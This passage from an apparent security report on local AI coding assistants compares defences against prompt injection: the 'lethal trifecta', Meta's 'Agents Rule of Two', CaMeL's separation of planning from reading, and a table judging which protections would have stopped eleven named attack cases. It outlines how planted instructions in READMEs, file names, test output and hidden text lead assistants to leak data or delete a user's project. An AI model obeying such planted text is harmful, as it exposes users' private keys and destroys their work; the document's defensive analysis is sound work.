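Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker who controls the untrusted content can steal private data from an assistant that has all three. Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of them, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove.

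A local assistant opened in a stranger's project on an everyday laptop usually has access to private files or keys, untrusted content, and the network. Blocking the network removes the last of these, and using a machine without private files or keys removes the first. Untrusted content is the hardest to avoid because the user opened the folder to work with it.

The trifecta is about theft, so it doesn't cover an assistant that deletes a user's tests. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is broader. It advises that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by requiring a person's approval.

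The rule is easy to remember and can guide how people divide their work. A user could have the assistant install and test a stranger's project on an empty machine, then open a new session, free of outside material, to work with private files. But a session with only two of the properties can still go wrong, since an assistant with no private data could delete the project it is working on. Human approval is also a weak fallback if people block only about one dangerous command in seven.

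CaMeL, which researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, gives the assistant all these powers but separates reading from acting. Suppose a user asks for the invoices in a downloads folder to be renamed by date and sender. One model is given only this request and writes a short program that lists the files, gets the date and sender for each, and renames it. A second model, which has no tools, reads each invoice and returns those two details. The harness runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and checks each action against a set of rules.

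A hostile invoice could supply a false date and cause the file to get the wrong name, but it could not add a step that uploads the user's bank statements, because the model that reads the invoice doesn't write the program. If the user had asked the assistant to email some files, the rules could also block an address that came from a stranger's document.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Isbarov and colleagues describe as having 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a system without this defence. That is a modest reduction for a protection that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

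CaMeL would be less useful for setting up an unfamiliar project, where the right steps are in the README. The planner can't work out what to install without reading the README, but reading it exposes the planner to malicious instructions again. CaMeL also can't make a stranger's code safe to run, so it is better suited to sorting documents or handling email than to getting a cloned project to work, which still requires an isolated machine.

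CapScope, the design that keeps permissions separate from instruction files, would fit coding better because the assistant can still read the project's advice. But a test command the user has permitted could run harmful code.

### Which protections would have stopped which cases

The table compares five protections with the published cases on users' own computers. "Yes" means the protection would have prevented the main loss, even if the model still followed the planted text. The entries are judgements based on how each attack worked, since nobody has tested all the combinations. Model resistance has no column because it could have helped in any case where a model made the decision, but not reliably.

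The sandbox column applies when the sandbox covers all the assistant's tools and blocks network access, even if the editor or harness runs outside it. The last column applies when the whole tool runs on a separate machine with no valuable keys or private files.

| Case | Project settings and Git programs disabled | Hidden text removed | Approval by a person or classifier | Sandbox without network | Separate machine without secrets |
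|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf file name | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot Chat file name | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| ReadSecBench READMEs | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| CIPR test and build files | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0DIN setup | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| jqwik test output | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Rules File Backdoor | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Miasma hooks and tasks | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
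| Contagious Interview | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| GitSpawn | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Cowork document | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

The smallest set of protections that covers most of the cases is a separate machine and the removal of hidden text. A separate machine would have prevented the loss in eight of the 11 cases, and removing hidden text would have dealt with two more. The separate machine is more dependable, because an attacker can get around the removal of hidden text by writing the same instruction visibly.

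A developer who has to use their main computer can get fairly close by disabling the project's settings and Git programs, removing hidden text, and using a sandbox without network access. Together, these measures would have stopped nine of the 11. They only partly cover the 0DIN case because its setup needs some downloads, and a network list that permits those downloads might also permit the harmful step.

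Regular contributors to a project have more trouble with either set of protections. They need the project's settings to do their work and a key to publish it, which made them the most natural targets for Miasma. They could keep the key on another machine and publish from there after reviewing the changes.

Neither set would have stopped an assistant that followed jqwik's instruction, because the assistant needs permission to edit the user's own project. A classifier might have blocked the deletion. A recent backup of the code, stored where the assistant couldn't reach it, would have limited the loss to work done since then.
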